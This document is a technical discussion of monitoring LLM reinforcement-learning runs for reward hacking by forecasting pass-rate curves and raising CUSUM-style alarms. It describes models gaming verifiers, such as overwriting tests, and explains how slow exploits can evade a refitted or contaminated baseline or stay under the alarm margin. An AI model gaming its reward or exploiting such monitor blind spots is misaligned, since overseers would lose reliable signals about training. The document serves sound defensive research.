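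The starting pass rate *R*<sub>0</sub> is fixed before the fit. Shen and colleagues, for example, set it to the model's score before reinforcement learning. The three remaining unknowns are still hard to fit together because a change in one can offset a change in another. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can match the early points almost as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint. The grid makes the search more reliable. Once *A* and *C*<sub>mid</sub> are fixed, the sigmoid becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope, *B*, is easy to find. The computer repeats this step for each of the 7,100 pairs of *A* and *C*<sub>mid</sub>.

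### The limits of the grid

This grid cannot return a ceiling above 0.80. That was not a problem in the original experiments, where the highest published ceiling was 0.71. But on an easier set of prompts, a healthy run might level off at 0.90. The fitted ceiling would then be 0.80 or less, and the run would later climb past it and trigger a false alarm. The lower limit can also be too high. Shen and colleagues found ceilings as low as 0.12 in their chess experiments, and this grid would have put them at 0.45.

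For monitoring, the grid should cover ceilings from just above the starting pass rate to 1. A best fit at the edge of the grid means that the data don't yet determine the ceiling, and the team should wait for more points. The candidate midpoints in the published procedure are about 400 GPU-hours apart, which is 16% of the standard recipe's fitted midpoint of 2,542. Some of the published fitted midpoints differ by only 118 GPU-hours, so Khatri and colleagues evidently used a finer grid for some fits. Spacing the candidate midpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale would give the same relative precision throughout.

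Some common ways of cleaning data are risky in a monitor. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) removes outliers, then fits sigmoids with a method that ignores the points with the largest residuals. This makes sense for comparing recipes, but it could discard a sudden jump in reward that may be the first sign of hacking. For runs too unstable to fit, the same paper takes the highest score reached as the ceiling. A monitor can't use this ceiling, because a run can't exceed its own highest score.

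The team should also freeze the curve once the fitting window closes. If it refits at every checkpoint, the new points will gradually pull the curve towards the run, and a slow rise from hacking may never produce a large residual.

### Testing the forecast on finished runs

The standard check is a back-test, in which a team fits the curve to the first part of a finished run and compares its forecast with the rest. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted the first half, as they did for their 100,000 GPU-hour run and their 16,000 GPU-hour runs. For the larger Llama-4 Scout model, they used only the first 16,000 of 45,000 GPU-hours. The later measurements again stayed close to the forecast.

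The last two columns below, calculated from the published fits, show how much of its total gain each run had made by the start and end of the forecast.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Forecast to (GPU-hours) | Gain made at start of forecast | Gain made at end of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
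| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

These tests were easier than they sound because all three runs had made at least 90% of their gain before the forecast began. If they started from a pass rate of 0.35, the pass rate had only another 0.01 to 0.03 to rise, so a forecast of no change would also have come close. The back-tests are good evidence that a stable run doesn't suddenly climb late in training, and an alarm for late hacking depends on this. They provide much less evidence about forecasts made near the midpoint.

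They also cover only recipes that stayed stable. The version of GRPO that Khatri and colleagues ran for comparison became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its answers ran over the length limit.

To test forecasts, a monitoring team should fit the curve to the first quarter, third and half of each finished run and record the residuals on the rest. If the forecasts only become accurate from the halfway point, the alarm cannot usefully start earlier. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* dropped half the points at random instead, and found that the fitted ceilings had a standard deviation of only 1.1%. But the remaining points still covered the whole run, including its end, so this is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy.

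An exploit can also spread along a sigmoid, so even a perfect back-test doesn't show that a run was clean. The answers in the test runs still need checking.

### A baseline from the run itself

The simplest baseline is the early part of the run itself. It matches the recipe exactly, down to the order of the prompts, and needs no other runs. It is often the only option for a very large run, since repeating a 100,000 GPU-hour run to get a baseline would double the compute.

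A weakness of fitting the curve to the run itself is that any hacking in the fitting window becomes part of the baseline. Suppose true performance will level off at 0.55, and an exploit that appeared early will eventually add another 0.10. The fitted ceiling will be about 0.65, and the run will follow its forecast to the end. The curve can reveal only a later change, such as a second exploit or a sudden spread of the first.

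*Checking the Checkers* reports that two of the models Khalifa and colleagues had first trained on a few examples of cheating began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues take their first measurement at step 100 and exclude roughly the first 1,000 steps from the fit. On that schedule, hacking that starts so early could take over before the fitting window opens.

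A team can reduce this risk by inspecting accepted answers from the fitting window. If it checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no hacks, it can be 95% confident that hacks make up less than about 1% of accepted answers from that window. This assumes the checker would recognise a hack.

### A baseline from earlier runs

A team can instead fit the curve to earlier runs of the same recipe that it has checked for hacking. This baseline is available from the first step of a new run and can expose hacking that begins before that run's own curve has bent.

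Wong and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model ten times with the loophole and ten times without it, changing the order of the data each time. The runs without the loophole are an unusually clean reference because they show how reward rises when that exploit is impossible. Outside an experiment, a team rarely knows every loophole, so it must judge its reference runs by inspecting answers.

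How clean a reference run looks can depend on the definition of a hack. *SimHack* counts an answer as a hack if the model writes a test function that would pass a trivial program returning 0, even when the model's solution is correct. Wong and colleagues put correct solutions with overwritten tests in a separate category.

Earlier runs must also closely match the new run's recipe. The table below gives the ceilings Khatri and colleagues fitted after changing one setting at a time.

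| Setting changed | Fitted ceiling | Difference from standard |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard recipe) | 0.610 | – |
| 8 answers per prompt instead of 16 | 0.585 | −0.025 |
| 24 answers per prompt | 0.590 | −0.020 |
| 32 answers per prompt | 0.595 | −0.015 |
| 512 answers per batch instead of 768 | 0.605 | −0.005 |
| 2,048 answers per batch | 0.645 | +0.035 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | +0.035 |
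| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.710 | +0.100 |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 0.595 | −0.015 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 0.615 | +0.005 |

Repeats of the standard recipe differed by up to about 0.02, so the smaller differences may be chance. The effects of model size, answer length and the largest batch are too big to be explained by chance. A team that used the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling for Scout would see a healthy run finish 0.10 above its baseline.

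A mismatched baseline can produce opposite errors in a single run. Suppose the standard recipe and the version with 2,048 answers per batch both start at a pass rate of 0.35. The larger-batch run would be about 0.06 below the standard curve at 16,000 GPU-hours, meet it near 35,000, and end about 0.03 above it at 100,000. A monitor using the standard curve would report an early plateau followed by an overshoot, even though no hacking occurred.

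The starting models also have to match in pretraining, not just size. Shen and colleagues fitted curves to ten runs that started from 20-million-parameter models with different pretraining. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for better-pretrained models. Small changes to the algorithm's settings can also matter. With one loss function, Khatri and colleagues saw the ceiling drop from 0.53 to 0.48 when they raised a limit on the size of updates from 0.26 to 0.27.

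Even a perfect match gives limited assurance, because repeats of one recipe can start hacking at very different times. *SimHack* ran eight recipes ten times each and used five runs of a recipe to predict the median hacking onset in the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that the next will stay clean for as long. It is even weaker evidence if the recipe changes, because sampling more answers per prompt or putting easy prompts first tended to make hacking start sooner.

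Undetected hacking in the reference runs makes the same hacking look normal in every later run. This can easily happen when all the runs start from the same model and use the same verifier, because they share any bad examples in the model's earlier training and any flaw in the grading. Adding more reference runs then makes the baseline more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the hacking.

When a team can use both the run's own early points and reference runs as baselines, it should fit them separately and compare the ceilings. If the early points give a clearly higher ceiling, reward hacking may already have begun in the fitting window, and the team should inspect the answers from that window before relying on the forecast.

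## How uncertain the forecast is

A forecast of the pass rate can be wrong because each measurement has sampling error, runs of the same recipe differ slightly, and the fitted curve depends on which part of the run it covers. For a stable run late in training, these errors come to about 0.02 or less. The largest error comes from estimating the ceiling, the pass rate at which the run will level off, because the early part of a run gives very little evidence about it. A forecast made too early can miss by 0.06 or more even when the run is healthy.

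### Sampling error

Khatri and colleagues' pass rate *p* at each checkpoint is based on 16,000 answers. If the answers are treated as independent trials, the standard error of *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/16,000), which is at most 0.004.

The real error is somewhat smaller because the prompts are fixed, so the only noise between checkpoints comes from sampling responses to each prompt. If the prompts' pass rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is about 0.003.

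A different set of 1,000 prompts would typically move the pass rate by more, about 0.011. That shift affects the whole curve, so it mostly cancels when a team compares a run with a forecast based on the same prompts. It does not cancel if the team replaces the held-out set partway through the run or uses reference runs measured on other prompts.

### Differences between runs

A run also depends on its random seed, which determines the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples. Khatri and colleagues trained their standard recipe three times to measure this effect. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they suggested 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error for *A*. They gave no margin for the steepness *B*, whose error may differ between algorithms.

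Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the three ceilings were evenly spaced 0.015 apart, their standard deviation would be 0.015, but the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would be 0.52 to 6.3 times that estimate, or 0.008 to 0.094. About 99% of runs would have a ceiling within 0.02 of the average if the true value were at the bottom of that interval, but only about 17% would if it were at the top. Five runs narrow the interval to 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate, and ten runs narrow it to 0.69 to 1.8 times.

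*PRIOR* (2026) shows how unsteady such estimates are. It trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from two starting points, using the same GRPO settings and three seeds for each. The standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.19 percentage points from one starting point and 1.08 from the other. With only three runs per starting point, this nearly sixfold difference is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

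Several other papers repeated their runs with new seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models of two sizes, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained a coding agent, and *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports a much larger spread across seeds than the rest.

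| Source | Setting | Runs | Standard deviation of final score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion parameters | 3 | up to about 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Tasks like those in training | 3 | 0.8 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Other tasks | 3 | 1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | Test sets of over 3,000 questions | 5 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
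| *SD-Search* | Test set of 125 questions | 5 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| *What Broke &amp; Why* | Its own runs | – | about 5 |

Most of these figures are in line with a margin of 0.02, but they do not measure the same thing. The *SD-Search* figures include sampling error, which is why the smallest test set has the largest spread. One of the three *OpenThoughts-Agent* runs used a different learning rate. All the figures describe final scores, whereas a fitted ceiling also includes error from the fit.

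*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) reports an extreme case. It trained 16 pairs of models on grade-school maths, with the two runs in each pair differing only in the order of their minibatches. The differences in final accuracy within pairs had a standard deviation of 9.9 points, which implies about 7 points for a single run. These runs reused a fixed pool of answers from the starting model instead of sampling new ones as the model changed, so they are a poor guide to ordinary reinforcement learning. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a new recipe will be as steady as the one Khatri and colleagues tested.

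*What Broke & Why* uses a standard formula to work out how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes, each recipe needs about

*n* = 2σ²(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the *z* terms add up to 2.8. With σ at 0.05, a difference of 0.05 needs 16 runs per recipe and a difference of 0.02 needs about 99. With σ at 0.015, a difference of 0.02 needs nine. By the same formula, it would take between 6 and 16 runs of each recipe to confirm the drops of 0.015 to 0.025 that Khatri and colleagues saw when they changed the number of answers per prompt.

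For a monitor, the spread between seeds matters most when the baseline comes from earlier runs. If three reference runs have ceilings with a standard deviation of 0.015, the 95% prediction interval for the next run's ceiling is their average plus or minus 0.075. With ten reference runs and the same standard deviation, the interval narrows to plus or minus 0.036. A forecast fitted to the run itself is less affected, since the early points already reflect that run's random variation.

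Grading more answers would barely reduce the total error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so eliminating a sampling error of 0.004 would only lower the total from 0.0155 to the seed spread of 0.015. Using more answers per prompt during training might help more. The spring model of Ghosh and colleagues predicts that the variance of reward around its plateau is inversely proportional to the number of answers per prompt, so going from 4 to 16 should halve the standard deviation. The gap between their runs visibly narrowed, but two seeds per setting are too few to check the predicted rate.

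### The choice of window

Khatri and colleagues refitted their 100,000 GPU-hour run over four different windows.

| Fitting window (GPU-hours) | Ceiling *A* | Steepness *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | 1.56 |

The fitted ceiling moved by at most 0.010, half the margin for variation between seeds. Only adding the second half of the run changed the fit, raising the ceiling and lowering the steepness.

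This is reassuring about where a window starts. But all these windows extend to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, by which point the run had made 93% of its gain. The refits therefore don't test the effect of ending a window early, which matters far more than where it starts.

The start of a less settled run can also affect the forecast. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models with several kinds of reward, and after one epoch their scores on HumanEval, a programming test, ranged from 7.3 to 73.2. The paper attributes this range mostly to how quickly each run learned the required answer format. Points from such a phase are of little use for predicting where a run will end up.

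Errors near the ends of a window also do the most damage. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains why for power laws in pretraining, where the fit is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the same algebra applies to the log-linear law. The forecast at a point *x*\* is a weighted sum of the *K* measurements, and measurement *j* has the weight

1/*K* + (*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x̄*)(*x*\* − *x̄*) / Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)²,

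where *x* is the logarithm of compute and *x̄* is its average over the window. Take five evenly spaced measurements and a forecast one full window length beyond the last. The weights are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. If the middle measurement is too high by 0.010, the forecast rises by 0.002. If the last one is too high by the same amount, the forecast rises by 0.014. A brief dip or jump just before the window closes can therefore throw the whole forecast off.

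*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that when the slope of a pretraining loss curve is uncertain, the forecast band widens as the forecast extends further beyond the data on a log scale. This happens even if the level at which the loss flattens out is known, and estimating that level from the same data adds more uncertainty. The ceiling of a reward curve corresponds to that level, so estimating it also makes the forecast less certain.

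### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Well before the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

*R*(*C*) ≈ *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)(*C*/*C*<sub>mid</sub>)<sup>*B*</sup>.

The ceiling and the midpoint enter this expression only through the ratio (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)/*C*<sub>mid</sub><sup>*B*</sup>, so early data can determine the ratio but not the two numbers separately. With *B* = 1.92, a run that would eventually gain twice as much, with a midpoint 43% later, would look the same at first. A LessWrong post, *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, derives the equivalent result for the ordinary logistic curve, which grows almost exactly exponentially while it is far below its maximum, whatever that maximum is.

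The problem continues for some time after the midpoint. For example, a run that starts at a pass rate of 0.30 could follow either of two curves. Curve 1 has the standard recipe's published values, *A* = 0.61, *B* = 1.92 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> = 2,542. Curve 2 has a higher ceiling (*A* = 0.70), a gentler slope (*B* = 1.565) and a later midpoint (*C*<sub>mid</sub> = 3,489). The differences below come from the unrounded values.

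| GPU-hours | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.383 | 0.384 | +0.002 |
| 2,500 | 0.453 | 0.449 | −0.004 |
| 4,000 | 0.518 | 0.521 | +0.003 |
| 6,000 | 0.560 | 0.580 | +0.020 |
| 8,000 | 0.579 | 0.614 | +0.035 |
| 16,000 | 0.601 | 0.666 | +0.065 |
| Unlimited | 0.610 | 0.700 | +0.090 |

From 1,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, the curves stay within 0.004 of each other, which is about the sampling error of one measurement. If the run follows curve 2 but the team fits the points up to 4,000 GPU-hours and gets curve 1, the run will have passed its fitted ceiling by 8,000 GPU-hours. By 16,000 GPU-hours, it will be 0.065 above the forecast, which is more than three times the margin for seeds and amounts to about 1,040 extra accepted answers out of 16,000 answers. The graph will look the same as if an exploit had begun to spread, even though there is no exploit. If the run follows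 curve 1 and the team fits curve 2, a healthy run will seem to flatten early.

A team could use more than one measurement. At the standard recipe's pace, a checkpoint every 100 steps gives about 17 measurements between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours. If the run follows curve 1 and each measurement has an independent error of 0.004, a ceiling of 0.70 lies near the edge of the 95% confidence interval. With errors of 0.003, the data would usually rule out that ceiling. But this assumes that the run follows a sigmoid to within a few thousandths, and there is no good reason to expect an empirical formula to be that accurate.

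Waiting longer before fitting the curve makes the forecast much more certain. The next table gives the approximate standard error of the fitted ceiling for a run on curve 1, assuming that the sigmoid is exactly right, the starting pass rate is known, and each measurement has an independent error of 0.004.

| Window ends at (GPU-hours) | Gain made by then | Standard error of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
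| 4,000 | 70% | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 84% | 0.008 |
| 8,000 | 90% | 0.004 |

Moving the end of the window from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours cuts the sampling error in the ceiling about sevenfold. The number of measurements rises from 17 to 44, which would cut the error by a factor of only 1.6 if the extra points covered the same part of the curve as the first 17. Nearly all the improvement comes from having measurements where the curve bends. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the sampling error is already smaller than the differences between seeds.

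Simulations of ordinary logistic curves show the same pattern. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), fits to noisy data that stopped a little past the midpoint gave limits between 0.83 and 1.70. When the data extended somewhat further, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18. The post also concludes that a few points spread across the curve are better than many points at one end. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), which covers uses such as epidemics and the spread of technologies, finds that sigmoids often fit past data impressively but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

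A rule such as waiting until a run has made 90% of its gain is hard to apply, because the share of the gain depends on the ceiling, which is uncertain. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the run has made 70% of its gain if it is on curve 1 and 55% if it is on curve 2. It is more practical to refit as the window grows and close the window only once the fitted ceiling has stopped moving. If hacking has already begun, however, the fitted ceiling may settle on the wrong value.

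### Evidence from other runs

Shen and colleagues trained chess models of four sizes, but only the runs with the smallest, at 20 million parameters, levelled off enough for them to estimate a ceiling. The runs with the larger models were too short, and they estimated that each would need about ten times more reinforcement learning compute.

They had more success with forecasts that did not need a ceiling. For each of 36 runs, they fitted the log-linear law and its links to pretraining on the other 35, then predicted the whole reward curve of the run they had left out. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.010 when they used the starting model's measured pretraining loss, and 0.019 when they had to predict that loss as well. When they left out every run of one model size, the error rose to 0.024 overall and 0.048 for the largest model. These figures are useful to a team building a baseline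 from related runs instead of exact repeats. If the team extends the baseline to a larger model than any in the reference set, the error could easily reach 0.05.

Cheng and colleagues ran one of the few forecast tests outside the work of Khatri and colleagues. They fitted the sigmoid and the log-linear law to two runs up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours used. The forecasts matched the later results well on maths benchmarks and on the average of all five benchmarks, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

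The more accurate formula also differed between the two runs. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off, as the sigmoid had predicted for most of the benchmarks. The log-linear formula forecasts higher scores than the sigmoid, so anyone monitoring the maths-only run with the sigmoid would probably have seen it finish above the forecast. But maths problems with known answers leave little to exploit, so this was more likely a forecasting error than a sign of hacking.

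This test was harder than the ones Khatri and colleagues ran because the benchmarks did not come from the same pool as the training prompts and the measurements were noisier. Some benchmarks involved skills that the model had not trained on at all. Each AIME score, for example, came from 30 questions with 32 answers apiece, which allows a standard error of up to 0.016, four times the maximum for 16,000 answers. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about forecasting scores on outside benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence against forecasting the pass rate on held-out training prompts.

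Most published tests also cover only short-range forecasts. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* fitted its curves to the first 71% of the measurements on average and kept the rest for checking. If the measurements are evenly spaced, the forecast extends to only about 40% more compute than the fit. A monitor that stops fitting at 4,000 GPU-hours and watches a run until 16,000 needs a forecast across a fourfold increase.

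Sparse measurements make even a short forecast uncertain. Some of the held-out fits by Ghosh and colleagues reached an *R*² of only 0.55 to 0.69, which means their residuals were 56% to 67% as large as the scatter around a flat line. With that much noise, a modest departure from the forecast looks the same as ordinary variation.

*R*² can also make a good forecast look bad. A nearly flat run has so little variation to explain that its *R*² can be very low even when the forecast is only slightly off. In the test by Shen and colleagues that gave a typical error of 0.019, the average *R*² for a run was −3.76, which would normally suggest a useless forecast. A monitoring team should report errors in units of pass rate, which it can compare directly with the size of a departure.

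### Giving a range instead of a single curve

Shen and colleagues used a parametric bootstrap to calculate 90% confidence intervals for their estimated ceilings. They added random noise to the fitted curve to create an artificial run, fitted a new curve to that run, and repeated the process 500 times. The interval spans the middle 90% of the resulting ceilings. The same curves also give a range for the pass rate at any later point in the run.

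The grid search that Khatri and colleagues use for fitting offers an even simpler method. For each candidate ceiling, the team records the smallest sum of squared residuals that any midpoint and steepness can produce. It then keeps every ceiling whose sum is no more than

1 + *F*/(*n* − 3)

times the overall minimum, where *n* is the number of measurements and *F* is the 95% point of the F distribution with 1 and *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. For 17 measurements, *F* is 4.6 and the limit is 1.33 times the minimum. Continuing the best curve for each remaining ceiling gives a range of forecasts. If the run follows curve 1 and the measurement errors are 0.004, a ceiling of 0.70 will often survive at 4,000 GPU-hours, and the range at 16,000 will then extend up to about 0.67.

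Both methods assume that the formula is right and that the errors at different checkpoints are independent. In practice, a model can score above or below its underlying trend for several checkpoints in a row, and the calculated range will then be too narrow. Long stretches of residuals with the same sign suggest that this is happening.

A Bayesian approach can use knowledge from other runs. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, 2023) trained a transformer on artificial learning curves drawn from a prior, a distribution over likely curve shapes. Given the first part of a real curve, the network estimates a probability distribution for the rest in a single pass. Its forecasts were competitive with earlier methods on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets of tables, images, text and proteins.

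Those curves did not come from reinforcement learning of language models, so the network would need a different prior. A team could build one from its own earlier runs. If all the clean runs of similar recipes had ceilings between 0.58 and 0.65, for example, the prior would make a ceiling of 0.70 unlikely, and the forecast at 4,000 GPU-hours would be much narrower than the data alone allow. But the forecast would then depend on the earlier runs being clean and comparable. A new recipe that is simply better than the old ones would rise above its forecast.

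## Setting an alarm

A team can use a forecast as an alarm once it decides how far a run may stray from the forecast and what to do if the run strays further. It should decide both before seeing the later measurements, because anyone who searches a noisy reward curve for something odd will usually find it.

### Freezing the forecast

The forecast should stay frozen once the fitting window closes, because refitting at every evaluation can hide a slow exploit. Suppose a run has levelled off, and an exploit then raises the pass rate by 0.001 with each measurement. After 30 measurements, the run is 0.030 above a frozen forecast. If the baseline is instead the average of the previous ten measurements, it trails the run by 5.5 measurements on average, so the gap reaches 0.0055 and stops growing. A refitted sigmoid can also hide the exploit by raising its ceiling to fit the extra reward.

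It is reasonable to keep updating the baseline when the fitting window is short. In *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) simulated data streams whose average changed after 100,000 observations. An updating method detected the change sooner than one with a fixed baseline estimated from only 1,000 observations. With about 100,000 observations, the fixed baseline was better at detecting very small changes. But these changes were sudden, so the updating method learned only from clean data until the change occurred. An exploit that spread slowly would contaminate the baseline as it was updated.

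A sensible compromise is to extend the fitting window only after the team has checked a sample of accepted answers from the new stretch and found no hacks. The team can also refit the curve separately and record the ceiling without using it in the alarm. It is normal for the ceiling to drift slightly, as Khatri and colleagues saw in their largest run, but a ceiling that keeps climbing from one refit to the next is a reason to read some answers.

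Even an alarm with a frozen baseline can miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and tested several detectors that compared prediction errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. Over a narrow range of drift rates, the detectors went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it. For one robot, the location of that range varied nearly tenfold depending on the detector's settings. The experiment did not involve reward curves, but a similar limit applies to them. If an exploit adds less reward by the end of the run than the forecast's margin of error, the alarm will probably miss it.

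### The prediction band

A prediction band is the range around the forecast in which a measurement from an honest run should fall with a stated probability, such as 95%. Its width depends on the error in the fitted curve, the spread between seeds and the sampling error of each measurement. If these are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ<sub>fit</sub>² + σ<sub>seed</sub>² + σ<sub>sample</sub>².

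For the standard recipe with a window that closes at 8,000 GPU-hours, rough values near the end of the run are 0.004, 0.015 and 0.004. The combined standard error is about 0.016, so a band of two standard errors extends 0.032 either side of the forecast. This counts a little of the fitting error twice, because the spread between fitted ceilings already includes some of it.

The full seed term is appropriate when the baseline comes from other runs. A team that fits the curve to the run itself can drop the seed term, which reduces the total to about 0.006. That figure is probably too optimistic, since it holds only if the sigmoid is exactly right. Back-tests on finished clean runs can show how much wider the band needs to be.

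A simulation can combine these errors without assuming that they are the same size throughout the run:

1. Resample the measurements in the fitting window, in short blocks of neighbouring points, and refit the curve.
2. If the baseline comes from repeat runs, shift the new curve's ceiling by a random amount that matches the spread between them.
3. Add random sampling error to each point after the window.
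4. Subtract the frozen forecast to get the residuals of one artificial honest run.

After a few thousand repetitions, the band is the range that contains the middle 95% of the residuals at each level of compute. Resampling in blocks preserves any tendency for neighbouring measurements to have errors in the same direction. A team with no repeat runs has to take its estimate of the spread between seeds from elsewhere, such as the 0.02 margin that Khatri and colleagues suggest, and should treat its band as provisional.

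### Three tests

The simplest test, called a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside the band. It is good at catching sudden jumps. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), it gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, for a given rate of false alarms. But it ignores earlier measurements, so ten residuals in a row just inside the band would not trigger it.

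A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals so that small but lasting shifts become visible. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub> be the residual at measurement *t* divided by its standard error. The sum starts at *S*<sub>0</sub> = 0, and the update rule is

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*).

The alarm goes off when *S*<sub>*t*</sub> reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the shift that the team wants to detect. In a normal run, subtracting *k* tends to pull the sum back to zero, and the maximum keeps it from going negative, which would delay the alarm if the reward rose later.

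For example, let *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.7, and suppose eight standardised residuals are 0.9, 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 1.1, 1.6, 0.8 and 1.3. None is outside a band of two standard errors. The sum goes 0.4, 1.1, 1.0, 2.0, 2.6, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.8, so it exceeds *h* and sets off the alarm at the eighth measurement.

Romano and colleagues point out that a CUSUM can have almost no power to detect a shift less than half the size it was designed for, because the allowance *k* cancels the shift. Their algorithm covers every possible shift size at once. With only 75 measurements, a team could get much the same result by running several CUSUMs with different values of *k*.

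In the third test, the team fits a straight line to recent residuals, say the last ten, and raises an alarm if the line rises too steeply. If the residuals are measured in standard errors and their errors are independent, the slope has a standard error of about 0.11 per measurement. A slope three times that large means a rise of about 3 standard errors across the ten points. This test can catch an exploit that starts to spread while the run is below its forecast, because the residuals rise even though they are still negative. It stops working once the exploit has finished spreading, because the residuals level off and the slope returns to zero.

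To detect an early plateau, the team can run the same tests with the signs reversed.

### False alarms over a whole run

Each measurement is another chance for a false alarm. If an honest measurement has a probability *p* of crossing the line, and the measurements are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *T* measurements is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

The largest run by Khatri and colleagues had about 75 measurements. With a one-sided threshold of two standard errors, *p* is 0.023, so about 82% of normal runs of that length would set off at least one false alarm. With three standard errors, *p* is 0.00135 and the share falls to about 10%. A threshold of about 3.2 standard errors lowers it to 5%. If the curve is fitted to the first half of the run, only about 37 measurements remain to be checked, and the shares for two and three standard errors fall to 57% and 5%.

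For a CUSUM, statisticians usually state the average run length, which is the average number of measurements an honest process produces before a false alarm. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives an example with *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 2.84, for which the average run length is 100. With that threshold, about half of honest training runs would produce a false alarm within 75 measurements, even though the average is 100. Raising the threshold to about 4.7 lowers that share to 10%.

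The next table shows roughly how many measurements this CUSUM and the rule of three standard errors need, on average, to detect a lasting shift. Both have the same false-alarm rate. The figures come from standard formulas for independent, normally distributed errors.

| Size of shift (standard errors) | One point outside the band | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 34 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
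| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so it makes sense to use both tests. But each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests that each flag 10% of normal runs would together flag 27% of them. To keep the total near 10%, each test should have a false alarm rate of about 3.5%.

Detection speed also depends on how often the team measures. Ten measurements at intervals of 100 steps take 1,000 training steps, which is longer than some whole runs. Hong found a similar problem at one level of drift, where the least stable of the simulated robots fell over about 25 steps after the drift began and no detector went off.

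### Why residuals are not independent

These calculations assume that the residuals are independent, but all the residuals in a run share one fitted curve. If the fitted ceiling is 0.010 too low, every late residual will be about 0.010 too high. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, make the same point about any chart that uses an estimated baseline. They describe a "self-starting" CUSUM that avoids this dependence by re-estimating the mean and standard deviation after every observation. For a reward curve, though, re-estimating would bring back the danger of fitting the baseline to a slow exploit.

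Shared error can lower or raise the false alarm rate, depending on whether the band allows for it. Suppose each measurement has an independent sampling error of 0.004, and a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.015 moves all the later measurements together. A band that includes both errors has a standard error of 0.0155. Over 75 measurements, a two-standard-error rule would then go off in about 8% of normal runs, compared with 82% if all the errors were independent. A band that includes only the sampling error is far too narrow, so a three-standard-error rule would go off in about 44% of normal runs instead of 10%, and the CUSUM would go off in nearly half.

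Once a shared error has pushed a run past the alarm threshold, the alarm may go off repeatedly, in which case ten alarms in a row are little more evidence of hacking than one.

Gandy and Kvaløy measured how much estimating the baseline can degrade a CUSUM chart, even when the baseline is only a constant average. When they set the threshold for an average run length of 100 and estimated the baseline from 50 past observations, the true average run length was below 50 in more than 20% of cases. To correct for this, they simulate the estimation error by resampling the past data, then raise the threshold until the chart meets its target with 90% probability. The correction delayed detection of real changes only slightly. They also applied the method to residuals from a fitted regression, which is closer to a reward curve, although a forecast beyond the fitted data can have larger errors.

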